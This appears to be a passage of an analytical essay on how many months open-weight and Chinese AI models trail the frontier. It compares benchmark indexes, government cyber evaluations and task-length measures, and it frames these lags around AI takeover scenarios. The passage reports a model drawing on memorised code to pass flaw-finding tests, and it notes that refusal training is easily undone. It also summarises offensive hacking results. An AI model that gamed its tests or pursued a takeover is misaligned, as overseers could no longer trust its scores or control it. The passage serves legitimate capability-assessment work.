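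Which explanation is right hardly matters for whether a leader would have near-peers. An AI defending against a takeover attempt would face problems that nobody had turned into a benchmark, so held-out tests are the better guide to how it would perform. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag on real work is even longer than those tests suggest, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores.

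Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from three points behind the leader to 12 when Artificial Analysis replaced its Intelligence Index in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October the model scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Four days later, Artificial Analysis launched version 5, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total. Opus 5.5 still scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) called this a major blow to a model that had just ranked fourth in the world.

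The model was the same on both dates, so the extra nine points come entirely from the change of tests. The use of private questions explains only part of this, because Artificial Analysis also made the index harder. Kimi trailed the leader most on scientific research tasks and on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where it scored 37% against the leader's 68%. Artificial Analysis does not describe either test as private. On a private set of research-level physics problems, Kimi scored 45% against the leader's 72%.

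Contaminated tests may distort score gaps more than they distort time lags. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' capability from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the models' ranking (the agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect). But it changed the distances between models enough to move the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 fall. A time lag depends only on the ranking, so contamination should distort it less, although near the frontier, swapping two models in the ranking can still change a lag by months.

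### Tests near their ceiling

Item response theory also shows how little a nearly solved test reveals. In CAISI's simple version, the information that one question gives about a model's ability is proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's 97% on OTIS-AIME this is 0.03, and at its 46% on ARC-AGI-2 it is 0.25. Treating the questions within each test as equally hard, one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is worth more than eight of the mathematics problems.

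Across all the tests, CAISI rates Opus 4.6 about 200 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means Opus has three times the odds of solving a given task. Tripling the odds raises a score of 46% to about 72%, but raises a score of 97% only to 99%. On OTIS-AIME, which has only 30 problems, that two-point gain is less than one problem. DeepSeek actually leads on that test by five points, or one or two problems. This is effectively a tie, and shows only that both models are good at this kind of mathematics.

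An index with many saturated tests shortens the measured lag, because a follower can appear to match the newest closed model when both score near the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests for this reason. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September because the best models had saturated it, and gave more weight to held-out tests to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of 2.2 months comes from an earlier version of the index that still included GPQA Diamond.

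Replacing easy tests with hard ones creates the opposite problem for older models. If all the models from 2023 score close to zero, their order is mostly noise. yaroslavvb had to exclude one small model from early 2024 because the modern tests ranked it above several open-weight models that were stronger at the time.

### Rules, settings and missing models

Epoch's figures differ partly because it uses different rules for when one model has caught up with another. When comparing China and the US, it counts two models as equal if they are within one ECI point of each other. In December 2025 one of the best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, while OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 146.8. Because the gap was 1.5 points, China had not caught up with o3, and its lag on 11 December was almost eight months. If Epoch had allowed two points, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3, and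 the lag would have been five months, counted from the next record holder, Grok 4, released in July. Epoch's October 2025 comparison of open and closed models was even more lenient, because it counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie.

Two indexes can disagree even when lag is calculated by the same rule. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026, about seven weeks less than its lag on the ECI. Both indexes use item response theory, and both calculations ignore near-ties. The remaining explanations for the gap are the selection of tests and the results available for each model.

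Small details of testing also affect scores. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai on how to format mathematics answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower, a bigger difference than between any two models in that report's mathematics results. CAISI also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is the right choice for measuring what a developer could do with its own model, but ordinary customers get a version that refuses more.

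Finally, the estimated lag depends on which models the tester includes. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but it may not have been the best one available. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it scored 52 that week, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a Xiaomi model both scored 54. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the ECI at release, so CAISI's eight-month estimate may fit DeepSeek better than Chinese models overall. Epoch had the same problem in October 2025, when it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was because some of the newest open-weight models had too few results to get a score.

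Missing closed models have the opposite effect, because a company may have reached the trailing model's level months before it released anything that good.

The choice of tests seems to affect the estimates most. It accounts for most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, while Epoch's change of rule raised its average estimate from four months to six.

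### Is the lag shrinking?

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolates open-source models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on the date in the title. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the forecast in June 2026 but didn't take it very seriously. Dborin repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis provided and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the others had grown moderately.

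The gap had not closed by 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index it was 11 or 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Dborin's flat average of five months was closer to the 93-day lag than the falling trend line was, although it was still well above it. The comparison is loose, because Dborin averaged 18 separate lags, whereas the Progress Index combines its tests into one score before the lag is measured.

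There was good reason to doubt the straight line from the start. A developer that learns from the leader's released models can copy them faster and faster, but copying always takes some time. The lag can reach zero only if an open-weight developer gets to a new level first, and faster copying is poor evidence that it can.

Other estimates of the trend contradict one another. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In Ihle and colleagues' study, the lag was smallest just weeks after that peak, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. R1 was a real jump over V3, which explains some of the difference. But yaroslavvb scored the 2024 models on tests from 2026, which were too hard for them, while Ihle and colleagues used many older benchmarks suited to the models of the time. Their approach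 is probably more reliable for the period around 2024. The growth they found in the lag since January 2025 appears in both their public and their private tests, which have no benchmarks in common.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, to address the problem of aging tests. It measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. No open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, stayed ahead for 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents, stayed ahead for 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era.

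This is the best evidence that followers are getting faster, but it rests on only three cases and depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the tests used. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and using that figure, the latest fall in catch-up time is less than a third. The method also measures progress towards a fixed target. While open-weight developers were catching up with Opus 4.5, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so the frontier was well past Opus 4.5 by the time they caught up with it.

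CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by eight months and GLM-5.2 by six, but much of the apparent improvement probably comes from a change of tests. For GLM-5.2, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had one of its worst results, and added a second hacking benchmark. On the eight tests used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher on the hacking challenges and within about two points of DeepSeek on everything else. On PortBench it scored 42% to DeepSeek's 44%, with error margins of about five points.

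The gap on the Intelligence Index also moved back and forth in 2026. The best open-weight model was six points behind at the end of April and nine in mid-June. In late October Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet released, was three points behind, and then twelve under the new version of the index. Raschka's figures for how far the leading open-weight models lagged at release show no steady direction either. The lag rose between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the next leading open-weight model arrives within two months of the frontier, the case that the lag is really shrinking will be much stronger. For now, the gap has narrowed most clearly in coding, while evidence from held-out tests up to mid-2026 suggests the lag is growing.

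## Lags in cyber and long autonomous tasks

An AI that tried to seize power, or that helped to stop such an attempt, would probably depend far more on hacking and long unsupervised work than on most other abilities. An average over many benchmarks can hide a large lag in either. Suppose a follower is two months behind in four fields and twelve months behind in a fifth. Its average lag is four months, but a leader could choose to attack in the fifth field, so the follower's longest lag may matter more than its average.

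The average can also understate a trailing developer's cyber ability. In October, Z.ai's best model was far behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

### Short tasks and a simulated network

The fullest public comparison in cyber is AISI's study of July 2026. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in a program. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suit three to ten years, and eight call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt.

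GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 matched both older models at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to say much about performance there. The overall result looks more solid, because every open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. CAISI, using other tests, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

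AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack alone. Its simulated company network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier, so DeepSeek's lag was longer than seven months.

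The difference between GLM-5.2's two lags may reflect only a small difference in skill. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic released those two models more than two months apart. Because the lag is measured from the release date of the matching model, stalling a few steps earlier can add months.

AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to get past a step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

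AISI had found lags of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag in cyber therefore seems to have shrunk, but AISI hasn't published the older results model by model, so outsiders can't check how much of the change comes from its choice of models.

The trailing models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a user could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but much less if it always gets stuck in the same place. On a real network, each failure might also alert the defenders.

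### Catching up with the models of April 2026

AISI matched open-weight models only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month range did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, released in July, and GLM-5.3, released in August, were the first real test of whether they would.

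*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, and on one of them, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 fell short of the most capable closed models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and awards points for each stage of progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable closed models reached the most serious stage, full control of the target, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any. All of Kimi K3's points came from partial progress, which would be of limited use to an attacker.

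On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two out of ten in the spring, according to the Korean news site Digital Today, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Ten runs each are too few to distinguish one success from two, but a difference between one and seven is unlikely to be luck.

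The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but CAISI's earlier scores allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which was level with Opus 4.6 from February. Kimi K3 was worse than GPT-5.5 from April, which scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report. The frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level between February and April, three to five months before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. The lag is short despite the very large score gap because frontier scores had just risen sharply. The estimate is rough partly because the institutes' overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, as the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

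GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks for further safety work. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If CAISI counted from the model's release, as it did with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 was roughly level with the frontier of April.

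Anthropic reached a similar view. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which they called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14% (also reported by AsiaOne). Anthropic has a motive to play down GLM-5.3 because it competes with Z.ai, but it also has a motive to stress how far the danger has spread because it had restricted Mythos over that danger. Anthropic's conclusion is easier to trust because CAISI's estimate also points to April.

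In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 about matched Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws but trailed it at building attacks. On CyberGym, which tests the first skill, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests the second, GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, so Z.ai's 54% is also consistent with GLM-5.3 being about where the frontier was in April, although the two testers may have set up the benchmark differently.

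The tie at finding flaws deserves less weight than the gap in building attacks. The security company Irregular examined runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of those runs, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code from training, which makes a planted change easier to spot, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory doesn't necessarily favor GLM-5.3, but the tests are a poor guide to how any model would handle software it had never seen.

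Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months, compared with CAISI's four. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart. Those two GPT models were six to seven months old when Mantell and Stewart's newsletter appeared in October. But when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, GPT-5.5, the first public closed model with a higher score, was only about four months old. CAISI and Epoch therefore hardly disagree about how good GLM-5.3 is, and Epoch's lag is longer because it was counted back from a later date.

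By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

| Tester | Model | What was tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network | more than 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
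| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7, counted in October |

A model can also be dangerous however far it trails the frontier. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Those attacks still work when a better model exists, unless somebody uses it to fix the flaws first.

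### Is the cyber lag longer than the average lag?

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cyber, compared with an average of four months in general capability. Most of that difference probably comes from how the lags were measured. The four-month average counts near-ties as catching up, and Epoch's stricter rule gave six months for general capability. The cyber figure seems to come from comparing scores directly, which is closer to the stricter rule.

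CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in cyber and six months behind overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, did worst on hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs. The cyber lag seems to differ among trailing developers, and lags in other specialties vary too. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

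Some of this variation reflects what developers choose to work on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that an evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's exploit-writing ability to be more than double its predecessor's. The business site KrASIA saw the model as progress in a narrower set of capabilities, not as evidence that Z.ai had overtaken its American rivals more broadly. A general index would give little warning of such a jump in one skill.

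Yet the jump did not clearly shorten the lag. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in June and GLM-5.3 about four months behind after its release in August. Closed models had improved so much between February and April that Z.ai had to more than double its model's skill at building attacks in about ten weeks to stay the same distance behind. A developer improving at its usual pace would have fallen further behind.

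Deliberately removing a skill distorts the comparison in the other direction. If Moonshot trained most of the hacking ability out of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, the model's lag on general benchmarks would barely change, but its lag in cyber might grow by many months. The longer cyber lag would be the right one for someone who can only download the published weights, at least until somebody trained the skill back in. But Moonshot could keep the more capable version for itself, so a comparison of published weights would make the company look like a much weaker rival than it was.

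Training a model to refuse to hack doesn't remove its ability to hack, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

### Lags measured by task length

Long autonomous work has its own measure. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then checks which ones a model can complete. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. If $h$ is the model's horizon and $t$ is the time a person needs, the fitted chance of success is

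$$p = \sigma\big(\beta \log_2 (h/t)\big),$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is item response theory again, with a task's length standing in for its difficulty.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio of

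$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74.$$

At any given time, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put open-weight models of the same date at about seven hours.

Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. That makes the boundary too sharp. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time at 12 hours and still sometimes succeeds at 24. Setting $\beta = 1$ (an invented value) gives the following chances:

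| Time a person needs | Closed model, 12-hour horizon | Open-weight model, 7-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 45% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 14% |

The two models look almost equal on one-hour tasks, but the closed model succeeds nearly twice as often on a day-long task. A benchmark of short questions would miss most of that difference, even though the difference would apply in full when an AI has to run a long operation alone.

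The time lag, however, is 4.4 months in every row. If a single ability determined success on tasks of every length, a follower would match the leader's earlier results on short and long tasks at the same time. The lag can be longer on long tasks only if those tasks also require something that followers acquire more slowly.

Keeping track of a lot of information may be one such skill. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to retrieve several facts from a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 89%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two months later, scored 41%. A model that loses track of what it found at step 5 may be unable to finish step 25, even if it could do each step separately. Training on long tasks also takes a lot of computing power. In reinforcement learning a model has to attempt a task many times, and one attempt at a day-long job can use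 as much computing power as a great many short questions. Developers with fewer chips would probably fall behind on long tasks first.

The measurements only partly support a longer lag on long tasks. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and almost seven on the network, which fits the pattern, as does DeepSeek V4 Pro's larger drop from short tasks to the network. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once. Closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Pogorelec, so GLM-5.3 may have been as much as eight months behind on this kind of work. In a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten.

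Mantell and Stewart describe a similar weakness in open-weight models on tasks other than hacking. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. The leading closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

However, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network about three months after GPT-5.5 first did, and Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is no longer than many estimates from ordinary benchmarks. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and only a handful of simulated networks have been tested. The best guess from these results is that trailing models lag a few months further behind on long tasks than on ordinary benchmarks, but there is considerable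 doubt about whether this is still true of newer models.

Mozilla also found that open-weight models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection has the same weakness as Dborin's forecast for December 2026, because catching up quickly is poor evidence that a follower could take the lead.

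## How DeepSeek and others caught up quickly

Lags of a few months are fairly new. Outside researchers waited almost two years for a downloadable model as good as GPT-3, and more than a year for one as good as GPT-4. DeepSeek then released a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model after about four months. How it did so matters for whether a leader would have near-peers, because some ways of catching up work only while the leader sells access to its models or publicizes its results.

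### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities) uses case studies to trace who matched it and when. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but delayed publishing it by about nine more, so outsiders would have thought DeepMind was much further behind than it was. Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3 with OPT-175B, and researchers still had to apply for the weights. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed.

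Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for followers was computing power, then expertise. Data cost little by comparison, and most of the ideas were public. Costs also fell quickly. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. The difference was partly because Meta's newer chips could be up to six times as efficient.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and also kept its lead for more than a year. In Epoch AI's runs of the science test GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33%, and Meta's downloadable Llama 3 70B, released 13 months later, scored 38%. That fits the lag of about a year that Epoch AI reported in 2024.

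DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, only seven months after GPT-4o came out. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. But they point out that OpenAI had built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. V3 had therefore caught up with a level that OpenAI had hardly raised in 21 months.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

V3 became famous for costing less than $6 million. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers only the final training of one model, not the earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also seems to leave out the cost of training the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning, because the report counts only 5,000 chip-hours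 for all of V3's post-training.

DeepSeek's total spending was far higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which would have cost about $1 billion.

The figure for the final run is plausible. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size, close to what DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can verify the model's size from the published weights, but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

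Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours on Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used on V3, for a model that was no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model's parameters among many small sub-networks and uses only a few of these for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also eleven times as many, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

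Amodei argued that V3 was on the industry's normal trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. American companies had developed comparable models roughly a year earlier, so V3 should have cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by an amount equivalent to roughly halving the training cost, which lowers the expected cost to about an eighth. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that was $45 million, V3 was exactly on trend, and if it was less, V3 cost more than the trend predicts.

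Two of the numbers in this argument are guesses, and only Anthropic could check the third. Amodei was also writing about a competitor, in an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports. But the basic point holds up, since the popular comparison set the cost of one training run against the entire budgets of American companies.

Amodei put V3 close to American models trained seven to ten months earlier. V3 came out six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was an updated version, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. If that is right, V3 may have fully caught up with the original Sonnet while still trailing a model that was two months old.

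### How DeepSeek trained R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method to itself. On GPQA Diamond, the finished o1 led the best downloadable model of the time by 20 percentage points. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and also published the recipe, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe in detail:

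1. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing the model any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding and other fields with checkable answers. A program rewarded correct answers and a tidy format. This produced R1-Zero.
2. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek collected thousands of its correct solutions, used people and V3 to rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model on the results.
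3. Another round of reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
4. DeepSeek used the improved model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, and trained on all of them.
5. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable questions with general requests. For the general requests, separate models scored how helpful and harmless the answers were.

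The rewards in step 1 matter only relative to the other answers to the same question. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each correct answer then has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some hard problems. At the start of training the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, and by the end of step 1 it solved 77.9%.

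| After step | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | ArenaHard (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 39.6% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 44.6% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| 5 (R1) | 79.8% | 49.2% | 92.3% |

Nearly all of the model's mathematical skill came from step 1, and the later steps mostly made it pleasant to use. It barely improved at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that checking a software repair takes a long time, which slows reinforcement learning, so they did little of it on software tasks.

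Step 1 also took little compute compared with building V3. It ran for 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter for each token generated or scored, and six for each token trained on. Even if every answer had run to the maximum of 65,536 tokens, the total would have been about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 4% of what the same rule gives for V3's pre-training. Chips work less efficiently when generating text, so the share of chip-hours would be higher, but most answers were far shorter than the maximum. This supports Amodei's view that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed.

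### How far behind R1 was, and what happened next

Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 is measured from the release of o1-preview. Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated o1, with similar results. The finished o1 came out in December 2024, so by that standard R1 was about six weeks behind. But Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 scored 12.1 points lower than o1 on their tests, and that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI and Google had released stronger reasoning models.

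CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, in September 2025 on 19 benchmarks. The US commerce secretary used the results to declare that American AI dominates, so the framing was political, but the scores fit what DeepSeek had written about its own weaknesses. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 in software engineering and cyber, where the gap was largest. In December, CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison:

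| Test | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (August) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November) | Claude Opus 4 (May) | GPT-5 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 84.3% | 66.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
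| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |

DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out in the same month. R1-0528 was better at mathematics and science, but Opus 4 solved nearly twice as many CVE-Bench tasks. R1 had caught up in the areas where a program can check an answer in seconds, while American developers had moved on to work that takes many steps. CAISI's setup probably makes the original R1, which could not use tools, look weaker than it was. CAISI scored it at 25.4% on software repair, about half what DeepSeek measured.

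The lag grew after January 2025. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, it was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but on software and hacking it still scored below Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old. In December, when DeepSeek released V3.2, Epoch AI's strict comparison put China almost eight months behind.

Amodei had predicted something like this. In early 2025 companies were spending very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could afford to build a good reasoning model, and expected it to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. The leaders did pull ahead again during 2025, but three Chinese companies were still within about eight months of the frontier in mid-2026.

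### Kimi K3 and the claim that the US lead was gone

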